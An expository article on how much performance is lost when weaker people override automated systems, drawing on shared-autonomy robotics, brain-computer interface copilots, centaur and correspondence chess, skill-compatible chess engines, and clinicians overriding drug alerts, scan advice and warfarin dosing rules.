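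In the recordings, some people who preferred the new system let the robot do most of the moving and gave only small corrections. People who preferred the blend often resisted the new system's movements, though at least one of them still finished faster with it than with the blend. The robot planned only by distance, so they may have resisted because it approached the objects in a way they did not want, which completion time would not measure.

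### The acceptable action closest to the command

Javdani and colleagues' robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards each. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), a neural network does without both. It learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, given the situation and the person's command. The software then rejects actions that are much worse than the best one and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the command. An action is acceptable if:

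value of the action ≥ (1 − t) × value of the best action

Each action's value is measured relative to the worst available action, and t is the software's tolerance. The software obeys every command when t is 1 and takes only the best action when t is 0. In effect, the rule lets the software disobey mistaken commands in limited cases.

In the example of the post, suppose steering right is worth 10, steering left 8 and going straight 0. With a tolerance of 0.6, every action worth at least 4 is acceptable. The software would obey a command to steer left but replace a command to go straight. It never averages left and right into a collision, because it only chooses among actions whose value it has estimated. It also stays close to the command because people steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse if the software keeps ignoring those commands.

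Reddy and colleagues first tested this "copilot" with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft at a marked site. The copilot could infer the site's location only from the pilot's commands.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
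| Sometimes presses the wrong key | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Only steers towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No pilot | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |

The slow pilot and the copilot show complementarity, since together they landed at the right site far more often than either did alone. Adding the pilot's commands raised the copilot's success rate by 26 percentage points, but it also raised the crash rate by three points. If performance is measured only by crashes, the pilot's commands caused an override loss.

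Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, in an easier version of the game with a sturdier spacecraft. All twelve succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. As in the simulation, the teams succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. The players found the copilot useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it kept the craft steady by slowing the descent too much.

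Four people also flew a real drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The copilot could find the pad but had no information about which object to face. The results followed the same pattern, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

The method chooses from a short list of actions, but many real controls vary continuously. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained software to make the smallest adjustment to a person's command that satisfies general constraints, whatever the goal. The adjustments also improved performance in Lunar Lander and a simulated drone task.

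### Poor steering and wrong goals

A person can lose performance by steering badly, and a robot can lose it by pursuing the wrong goal. Let s be the chance that the person steers successfully to their own goal. Let g be the chance that the robot has the right goal, and r the chance that it then carries out the task. If reaching the wrong goal counts as failure, full autonomy is better than the person alone when:

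g × r > s

| Example | Person alone, s | Right goal, g | Robot's execution, r | Full autonomy, g × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a tremor, one cup on the table | 30% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Skilled pilot, four possible camera targets | 80% | 25% | 95% | 24% |

When there is only one cup, the robot has almost nothing to learn from the person, and giving them any control mostly adds error. Better flying hardly helps a fully autonomous robot when there are four camera targets, because even a robot that flew perfectly would fail three times out of four if it had to guess the target.

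Shared autonomy is meant to let the person choose the goal and the robot carry it out. If there were four cups on the table and the robot could infer the right one from the person's shaky commands 90% of the time, it would succeed in about 86% of attempts. The person alone would still succeed in 30%, and a robot choosing a cup at random in about 24%.

Combining a person's commands with the robot's plan fails when the person wants something the robot has no model of, because the robot then steers them towards a different goal. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues designed a robot that checks whether any of its known goals explains the person's commands (*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*). If none does, the robot returns control to the person, watches them do the task and adds the new goal to its list.

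People also adapt to the robot. Aronson and Short (2024) had participants steer a ball on a computer to pop bubbles. The participants noticed when the assistance changed and worked out new strategies to raise their scores. The loss from a wrong goal may therefore shrink with practice, as people learn to steer against the robot's mistakes, and a short experiment with new users would not measure this change.

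### Brain-computer interfaces with an AI copilot

Brain-computer interfaces translate brain activity into commands. Those that read signals through the scalp are noisy, so a user may have a clear goal and still be unable to steer. Strong assistance should help most in these cases. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system by Lee and colleagues that pairs a scalp-based interface with an AI copilot. A neural network extracts patterns from the brain signals, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy readings, uses them to predict the user's intended movement.

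With the copilot, healthy participants moved a cursor to its targets at 2.1 times the rate they managed without it, and a paralysed participant did so at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also used the system to pick up and place objects with a robotic arm, which they could not do without the copilot but did successfully 93% of the time with it.

These figures compare the team with the person alone, so they don't measure what the copilot would have achieved by itself or what the person's commands added. They may also provide little evidence about wrong goals, since the review lists environments with unknown targets as future work.

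Task success may also not capture everything users care about. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* that highly automated systems reduce disabled users' sense of empowerment. They built a kitchen system that lets several users direct several robots through brain signals, muscle activity and eye movements. It offers assisted steering, shared autonomy and full automation. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial on this and other work, reports that more autonomy reduced users' workload while preserving accuracy and efficiency.

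Full automation looks best on those measures alone. But if someone who usually relies on a carer values doing a task themselves, that should count in the result too. A slower or clumsier action of their own can be worth more to them than a perfect one by the robot.

### Learning from a weak operator's corrections

Engineers often use people's corrections to train robots, so a bad override can also make a robot worse at later tasks. The simplest training method, behavioural cloning, teaches a robot to copy recorded demonstrations. Small errors take the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes more errors. The total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

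DAgger limits how fast a robot's errors add up by asking an expert for the right action in situations the robot's own actions have led to. The total error then grows in proportion to the task's length, so on a task ten times as long it would be about ten times as large instead of 100 times. In a variant, HG-DAgger, the expert takes control when the robot goes wrong. Both methods still train the robot to copy the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

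*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the timing of people's corrections instead of their content. The method gives a penalty of 1 to the robot's action just before a person steps in and no penalty otherwise. The robot then learns by trial and error to prompt fewer interventions. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, while RLIF would teach it to avoid getting so close to a collision.

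Luo and colleagues compared the methods using simulated experts of varying skill. The results below are for the weakest experts, and a score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert that does the task optimally.

| Task | Expert's own score | DAgger | HG-DAgger | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robotic hand | About 10 | 9 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
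| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 12 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 20 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With well-timed interventions, RLIF far outperformed its teachers. Its advantage was smaller with a strong expert. On the pen task, with an expert that scored about 90, RLIF scored 88, DAgger scored 78 and HG-DAgger scored 73.

Although these weak experts acted badly, they were good at judging actions. Each used a separate estimate of how good different actions were. When its own action scored sufficiently higher than the robot's on that estimate, the expert stepped in 95% of the time. When Luo and colleagues made the estimates less accurate, the robots learned less.

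Their mathematical guarantee has the same condition. With DAgger, the robot's shortfall from the best possible result is at most the expert's shortfall plus an error term. With RLIF, the limit uses either the expert's shortfall or that of the standard the expert judges by, whichever is smaller, plus the same error term. If the best possible score is 100, the expert's actions score 20 and the standard scores 90, the limit before adding the error term is 80 with DAgger and 10 with RLIF.

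RLIF therefore depends on people choosing the right moments to step in, which the bail judges and hiring managers did badly. Those moments may be easier to recognize in robot tasks, because seeing that an arm has missed a hole is easier than predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. With a human operator intervening, a real robotic arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. But the operator was an expert, so these results don't show that RLIF can overcome a weak human teacher.

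*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) studies the same problem for a learning program whose teacher, another program, can take control. It proves that under earlier methods, the behaviour that generates the training data can be no better than the teacher's. Its method, TS2C, removes this limit while guaranteeing a minimum level of performance and safety. In simulated control tasks, programs trained with TS2C learned efficiently from teachers of different quality, while the teacher's performance largely limited programs trained by other methods.

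## What chess shows about weaker players choosing the moves

Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than the best human players since about 2005, but people still enter competitions where they can consult an engine and then play a different move. Some have found better moves than their engines did. No one knows whether people still improve on engines overall, because almost every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. Experiments with simulated players show that the performance lost by letting a weaker player move also depends on the position the stronger player leaves them.

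### How an engine scores an override

Chess largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes. A researcher can set up the exact position in which a person overrode an engine and use a strong engine to estimate the chance of winning after either move. The difference between the two estimates is the estimated loss from the override. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, note that both sides have the same pieces and the same time, so differences in results mostly reflect differences in skill.

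The estimate also accounts for later moves. Suppose the engine's move would keep a 60% chance of winning and the person's move leaves 20%. This one override lowers the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, even if the engine chooses every move from then on. Good moves afterwards can't win those points back unless the opponent makes a mistake. A person who agrees with the engine on 39 moves out of 40 can therefore lose the game by overriding it once.

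An engine may wrongly score a move as a mistake when the move is part of a plan too long for the engine to calculate. The engine that judges an override should therefore be stronger than the one the person overrode.

### Centaur chess and Kasparov's claim

A centaur is a chess team in which a human consults one or more engines and chooses the moves. Some of the world's top players tried this in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. The best-known events were eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, in which players could use any computer help they liked.

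Two American amateurs won the 2005 tournament, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov as concluding that a "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

"Process" here means how people organise their work with the engine. In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the correspondence player Wolff Morrow described his own. He listed possible moves by type, such as pawn moves and knight moves, and made the engine examine ones it had passed over. He then played out its suggestions, assessed the resulting positions and went back to look for alternatives. He did not always pick the move the engine rated highest. Morrow was still using a computer from 2008, and thought that players who merely copied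 a powerful engine could get a decent rating but would not reach the top.

A single tournament is weak evidence for Kasparov's claim, since the winners may have been lucky. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from overriding the engines, because a person who directs an engine towards a neglected move may then play a move that the engine now recommends.

### Freestyle teams against engines alone

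Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared many more games in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines playing alone in the same period. Each performance covered at least 100 moves. An engine called Stockfish 4 then analysed the games, and Regan calculated three measures of quality:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's own choice
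- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the move was than Stockfish's choice by Stockfish's estimate
- the same average, with errors scaled down when one side was already well ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions

The teams were far ahead on matching moves, with 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. If teams and engines had been equally good at this, each would have had about half. But on both measures of average error, the teams had slightly fewer of the best performances than the engines.

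These results are compatible because the match rate measures how often a player chooses Stockfish's move, not how much worse the other moves are. Suppose a team matches 60% of moves and loses an average of 0.15 pawns on the rest, while an engine matches 55% and loses an average of 0.12. The team's average error is 0.060 pawns per move and the engine's is 0.054, so the engine does better despite matching less often.

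The engines may also have had more time. Regan attributes their lower average error to one series of test matches, which supplied half of the engine performances. In those matches, engines had two hours for their first 40 moves. The freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

Regan's choice of analysing engine could also have biased the comparison. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Related engines tend to choose similar moves, so those teams might have scored well because their moves resembled Rybka 3's, not because they were good. Regan therefore repeated the analysis with Stockfish 4, whose only forerunner in 2005–2008 was an engine called Glaurung. The teams still led in matching the engine's moves.

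The analysis may still be biased against good moves that take longer to find, because Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan argues that such an analysis can still distinguish better play from worse on average, as a net can measure the density of particles even if most slip through. His argument is reasonable for ranking players, but less so for judging the few moves where a person saw further than an engine.

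The game records also don't include what each team's engines recommended. The teams might have matched Stockfish more often because they overrode their engines well, or because they ran several engines and played the move most of them recommended. Regan's study therefore compares the teams with engines in general and can't measure the override loss.

### The skills that still predicted results

Krakowski and colleagues asked which human abilities matter once everyone has an engine. They followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament up to 2017. In conventional chess, players had no help. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, people selected and adjusted the engines, which then chose every move.

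| Format | Games in the main analysis | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 39% |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% |
| Engine | 122 | 77% |

Chess ratings rise and fall with a player's results. In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a player's conventional rating no longer predicted wins, and a higher rating was associated with only very slightly fewer losses. The engine's rating did not predict results either, probably because strong engines were cheap or free and opponents could use equally good ones.

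A separate centaur skill, which Krakowski and colleagues estimated from players' earlier centaur results, did predict wins in centaur games. A player whose centaur skill was one standard deviation higher was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Using past results to predict later ones is somewhat circular, so they also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Centaur skill had no clear relationship with ordinary chess skill.

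Being good at chess did not make someone good at choosing moves with an engine, which supports the part of Kasparov's claim about weak and strong humans. The results do not support the part about beating a strong computer playing alone, because every centaur in the data played against other centaurs. The better centaurs may have found good overrides or just made fewer bad ones.

Later research has done little to settle this. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found that few examined collaboration between people and AI.

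### World championships with almost no wins

Correspondence chess has become the main form of centaur chess. Players submit moves from home, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. The table below uses figures compiled by the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) for the first 32 world championship finals and the ICCF's own figures for the 33rd.

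| World championship final | Years | Games | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 92.6% |

Even these figures overstate how often good players beat each other. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws. The 33rd final had ten wins, all resulting from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*), and ten players shared the title.

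Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins, one of them from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes how he could once out-research his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an ending he could not win because his opponent could block his pieces. He moved a rook instead and won a different ending. His opponent also had access to engines, so this is a clear case of a person gaining from an override.

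Since then, engines have started using neural networks, and Edwards thinks humans' main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked in place. In an interview with Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, he called computers "miserable planners". His example is a game from the 32nd final in which he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a single pawn. He could not finish the plan, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The game was drawn, so his plan may have gained him nothing over letting the engine play, even if no engine would have found it.

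### Why the draws don't settle the question

If both sides can avoid serious mistakes, a chess game will probably be drawn, and any move that keeps the draw leads to the same result. A long series of draws could therefore mean three different things:

- The players copy their engines, so they make no difference.
- They sometimes choose worse moves, but not bad enough to lose.
- They sometimes choose better moves, but their opponents' engines still find a defence.

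There is also no comparison with an engine playing alone, because every finalist is a person with an engine. The finalists could draw with one another whether they all played better than an unaided engine or all played slightly worse.

All 126 games that ended normally in the 33rd final were draws. If more than about 2.4% of such games had a loser, the chance of 126 draws would have been less than 5%. Overrides bad enough to lose a game must therefore be rare among these players, who have days to check each move. But some of the draws could be games in which a player had a winning position, overrode the engine and threw away the win.

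Weaker correspondence players appear to lose games by overriding their engines. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess website Lichess, one contributor describes a qualifying game in which a player made a capture that even a weak engine rejects immediately. The contributor blames the player for interfering with the engine. That is plausible, but the player may have entered the wrong move by accident.

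A contributor to the same discussion suggests supplying the missing comparison by entering correspondence tournaments, playing whatever Stockfish chooses after three minutes and seeing whether every game is a draw. If so, human judgement would be unnecessary for drawing at that level, though it might still help to win. A more sensitive test could have centaurs play unaided engines from openings that favour one side, playing each opening twice with the colours reversed, as engine tournaments do. More games would have a winner, so a difference in strength would be easier to detect.

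### Letting a coin decide who moves

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied how a strong player should act when a weaker one may choose the next move. In its "tag team" games, each side had a strong engine and a weak one. A coin flip before every move decided which engine would play it, and the two could not consult each other. The coin flip acts like an override that happens at random half the time, so the results don't depend on how well anyone chooses when to step in.

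The weak player was Maia 1100, a neural network trained to predict the moves of people rated about 1100 on Lichess, who are better than only about 20% of players there. One team paired it with Leela, an engine of superhuman strength. The other paired an identical Maia with one of three engines that Hamade and colleagues had designed for the format:

- The "expector" considers every combination of strong and weak players who might make the next two moves, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning.
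- The "tree" engine searches ahead using only Maia's own judgements about likely moves and good positions.
- The "attuned" engine is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 tag-team games.

A team's win share is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games, so equal teams would each score 50%.

| Maia's partner | Win share against Leela's team | Win share against Leela in ordinary chess |
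|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Another Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, but they beat it when each side had to share its moves with Maia. Being weaker, and therefore more like Maia, is not enough to explain their wins, because a second Maia was a terrible partner.

To find out where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured the win-probability loss of each move:

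win-probability loss = chance of winning before the move − chance of winning after it

Leela estimated these chances on a scale from 0 to 100. A perfect move has a loss of zero, and a move that reduces the chance from 60 to 45 has a loss of 15. In the games between the expector's team and Leela's, the averages were:

| Team | Strong engine's average loss | Maia's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's | 1.16 | 4.21 |
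| Expector's | 1.37 | 3.37 |

A coin toss decides which member of a team moves, so both members face the same mix of positions on average. The difference in the quality of their moves therefore measures the immediate loss from letting Maia move instead of its stronger partner. This loss was 3.05 points on Leela's team and 2.00 on the expector's. The expector's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but the Maia on its team made moves that were 0.84 points better than those of the identical Maia on Leela's team. For every two moves, one by each member, the expector's team lost 0.63 points less than Leela's team.

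### Leaving a position the next player can handle

Leela normally chooses moves as if an equally strong player will continue the game. This can lead to a position with only one good move, which Leela would find and Maia would probably miss. Suppose an engine must choose between two moves:

| | Chance of winning if a strong player moves next | Chance if a weak player moves next | Average with a coin flip |
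|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp move | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Safe move | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |

The sharp move is better than the safe one unless there is more than a 20% chance that a weak player will take over from the strong one. An agent that people often override may therefore need to act differently even when nobody is overriding it. The same applies to an automated car that may have to hand control to a distracted driver.

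However, the expector's success came partly from helping its own partner and partly from setting traps for the Maia on the other team. Hamade and colleagues separated these effects by building one version that only set traps and another that only helped its partner. The first had a win share of 62.5% and the second 57.0%. The lower figure is more relevant to work such as driving or medicine, where there is usually no opponent to trick.

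The gap between the two Maias was largest when their teams were close to winning, because a weak player's bad move could then reduce the team's chances more. In a losing position, even a very good move by Maia could not improve the team's chances much. If this is true elsewhere, an override by a weaker decision-maker will tend to reduce performance most when the agent has been doing well.

### Choosing the piece but not the move

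Hamade and colleagues also tested "hand and brain" chess, in which the stronger player, the brain, names a type of piece and the weaker player, the hand, decides how to move it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often chooses a worse move as the brain if it suits a weaker partner. The three engines' teams again beat Leela's, with win shares of about 55–60%.

This arrangement limits the weaker player's choice without removing it. When the limit led Maia to the move the brain had selected, that move was 4 to 6 points better on average than the one Maia would have made freely. But sometimes Maia moved the right type of piece in the wrong way, and the result was 1 to 2 points worse than its free choice, so following part of a stronger player's plan can be worse than ignoring it. The benefits were still larger overall, since Maia choosing freely scored only 40% against Leela and Maia together.

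### Partners with different weaknesses

The expector used a copy of Maia to predict Maia's moves, so it had unusually detailed information about its partner. Hamade and colleagues tested how much this mattered by pairing it with 23 models of individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900, whose moves it predicted with a general model of players of similar strength. Its median win share fell to 53.3%, but it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 partners.

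The expector's team scored only 44% against Leela's when the successor was a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia 1100 but played in a different style. Knowing the successor's strength was not enough, because equally weak players can make different mistakes.

Overestimating the partner's skill was safer than underestimating it. Engines designed for Maia 1900 still beat Leela when they played with Maia 1100, which imitates less skilled players. Engines designed for Maia 1100 sometimes lost when the weaker players were Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suspect these engines had learned to play risky moves to exploit mistakes that better players did not make.

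All the weaker players in these experiments were simulated, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. A person might learn to understand a partner's style over several games, which Maia cannot do. People are also more likely to override an engine when its move looks wrong to them, rather than stepping in at random. An engine that plays understandable moves might therefore prompt fewer overrides and reduce the performance lost to each one.

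## When clinicians override drug alerts, doses and test advice

Unlike chess engines, which play better than the people who override them, much of the software that advises clinicians has less information than they do. Clinicians override most drug alerts, often with good reason. Departing from advice on scans and doses looks more harmful, but most of that evidence is observational, and clinicians may depart from the advice most often with patients who would have done badly anyway.

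### How software produces an alert and records an override

Clinical decision support is software that warns or advises clinicians about drugs, doses, tests or diagnoses. Most drug alerts come from fixed rules. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a table of known problems, such as allergies, pairs of drugs that interact, and doses too high for someone with weak kidneys. If it finds a match, it usually opens a window that the doctor must respond to before continuing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, a 2026 overview, found that these pop-ups are the most common form of alert in practice.

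A doctor who gets an alert can change the order or sign it anyway, which the software logs as an override. The log contains little information about the doctor's reasons. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, including one by Wong and colleagues in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors there gave a reason for 28% of the overridden drug interaction alerts that the researchers examined. Two thirds of those reasons were "will monitor", but the log did not show whether anyone monitored the patient.

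Written guidelines and dosing rules often produce no log, so researchers compare what the doctor did with what the rule would have recommended. The doctor may never have looked at the rule.

### Why so many drug alerts are irrelevant

Karen Nanji and colleagues studied a 793-bed teaching hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). The clinicians overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but the share varied enormously by type:

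| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% |

The hospital built its own software, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems. HealthExec's *Study* reports that in Nanji's earlier study of outpatients, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and about half of the overrides were appropriate.

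Many alerts are irrelevant because the rules use too few facts. In the Boston intensive care units, paracetamol set off more of the overridden allergy alerts than any other drug. In about 90% of those cases, the recorded allergy was to a combination product, such as paracetamol with the opioid oxycodone, and the patient might have reacted to the other ingredient. The software also warned about two blood thinners when a doctor was switching from one to the other.

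At another teaching hospital, one such pair of blood thinners caused half of the 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. In an emergency department, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*). That sample covered 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

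False alarms can also make later overrides worse. The 2026 study *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many false alarms start to override by habit and miss the alerts that matter.

### Harm after an override

Wong and colleagues also had two pharmacists judge 2,448 overrides against criteria fixed in advance, and the pharmacists found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those judgements, checked whether patients were harmed. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides. The reviewers found 56 injuries or other adverse events among these, or 3.4 per 100 such overrides, of which only four were definitely due to the drug.

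The study's main result was 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. If 18.4% of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, these rates would imply about 86 events, but the study's total was 56. This is probably because both rates are simple averages over five types of alert, which gives 21 overrides of age-related alerts as much weight as about 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. In a regression on the individual overrides, the odds of harm were still about six times higher after inappropriate ones.

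Even that figure does not measure the override loss, because it compares two groups of overrides rather than comparing overriding an alert with accepting it for the same patient. The two groups of patients also differed from the start. Many alerts concerned drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a measure of heart rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging an override, and the other reviewers counted an interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event. Patients who started close to that limit were therefore more likely both to have their override judged inappropriate and to cross the limit, whatever the doctor did.

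One patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds. After a doctor overrode a drug interaction alert for trazodone, the patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed this as a possible drug injury.

### Why the override rate doesn't measure harm

The hospital with the 38,409 "very severe" alerts had almost the same override rate as the Boston intensive care units, but reviewers there objected to far fewer overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a lower override rate in primary care, but more objections.

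| Setting | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides that reviewers objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, very severe interactions | 88.2% | 3.2% |
| Boston intensive care, five types of alert | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Primary care, interactions | 60% | 31.8% |

The last column allows only a rough comparison. In the first row, an objection means that a pharmacist recommended changing the prescription, while the other two studies used researchers' criteria. The primary care sample also came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

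Like the bail judges, doctors who override equally often can get very different results. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 alerts, of which 73 are relevant, and each overrides 900. The first accepts all 73 relevant alerts and 27 others. The second accepts 100 at random, of which about seven are relevant, and overrides the other 66 relevant alerts. If one in ten overridden relevant alerts leads to an injury, the first doctor's overrides lead to no injuries and the second's lead to six or seven.

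A low override rate can be misleading too. The Boston doctors overrode only 2.3% of age-related alerts, but the pharmacists judged 18 of the 21 overrides they reviewed to be inappropriate.

### Scans for blood clots in the lungs

Advice on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, has a better basis than most drug alerts. Missing a clot can be fatal, but scanning everyone exposes many healthy people to radiation and contrast dye. Doctors can estimate the risk of a clot with a points system called the Wells score. If the score is 4 or less, a normal result on a blood test called D-dimer makes a clot very unlikely.

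The software in one American emergency department recommended the blood test first for these low-risk patients. Doctors overrode this advice by ordering scans without the test or despite a normal result, which accounted for 589 of the 2,993 scans they ordered between January 2011 and August 2013.

| Doctor's decision | Scans | Clots found | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
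| Overrode the advice | 589 | 25 | 4.2% |

After adjustment for risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were still about half as high when doctors overrode the advice. But the patients in the first row had a high score or an abnormal blood test, so their scans should find more clots even if every override was sensible. Comparing only low-risk patients gave similar results but has the same problem, because those in the first row still had abnormal blood tests.

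A better comparison is with what would have happened if the same patient had had the blood test first. Of the 589 overrides, 563 involved no test. Most of the patients with clots would probably have had an abnormal result and then a scan, so the overrides found few clots that the advice would have missed. The main harm was the scans that a normal result would have prevented. If 40% of the 563 patients would have had a normal result, 225 of the scans were unnecessary, but the true share is unknown because nobody tested them. In the other 26 cases, the test was normal and the scans found no clots.

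Signs of a clot that the score leaves out could have justified these overrides, but the 4.2% yield suggests that the doctors rarely had strong evidence of this kind. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* reports better results at a second hospital, where scans ordered on a hunch found clots in 15% of patients, close to the 17% for all scans. Both studies include only patients who had a scan, so neither shows how often doctors wrongly skipped one.

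The override rate also depends on which rule is used to measure it. AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* describes a study in which 25% of scans went against one version of the Wells criteria, 37.3% went against another, and 21.7% went against all three sets of criteria that the researchers applied.

Introducing such advice can help even when doctors remain free to override it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that scans in one emergency department fell from 26.4 to 21.1 per 1,000 patients after it adopted the software, while the share of scans that found a clot rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that scans found about 2.1 clots per 1,000 patients instead of 1.5. Cutting needless scans would not increase the number of clots found, so doctors must also have chosen better whom to scan, or something else must have changed at the same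 time.

### Following a warfarin dosing rule

Warfarin prevents clots but can cause dangerous bleeding, and the right dose varies with diet and other drugs. Clinicians adjust it using a blood test called the INR, which should usually be between 2 and 3. Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, give a typical rule:

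| INR | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Increase by 15% |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | Increase by 10% |
| 2 to 3 | No change |
| 3 to 4 | Reduce by 10% |
| 4 to 4.99 | Skip one day, then reduce by 10% |
| Above 5 | Stop until back in range, then reduce by 15% |

*Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice is responsible for differences* (Van Spall et al., 2012) measured how often the doses given to 6,022 patients at 912 centres in 44 countries agreed with a similar rule. For each 10% increase in a centre's agreement with the rule, its patients spent 6.12% more time in the safe range. Their rate of strokes, other clots blocking an artery and major bleeds was 8% lower, although the confidence interval ran from a 15% reduction to no difference.

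This comparison is observational because RE-LY, the trial that supplied the data, randomised patients to warfarin or a newer drug and did not randomise centres to follow or ignore the dosing rule. Van Spall and colleagues also could not verify that anyone had used the rule, so a dose that differed from it may not have been an override.

Unstable patients can produce the same pattern even if departing from the rule does no harm. When the INR is in range, the rule is easy to follow because it says to change nothing. Suppose clinicians always follow it then, but only half the time when the INR is out of range. Doses will agree with the rule 95% of the time for a patient who is in range at nine tests out of ten, and 75% of the time for a patient who is in range at five out of ten. Better adherence would appear to make patients more stable, although in this example stability causes the better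 adherence.

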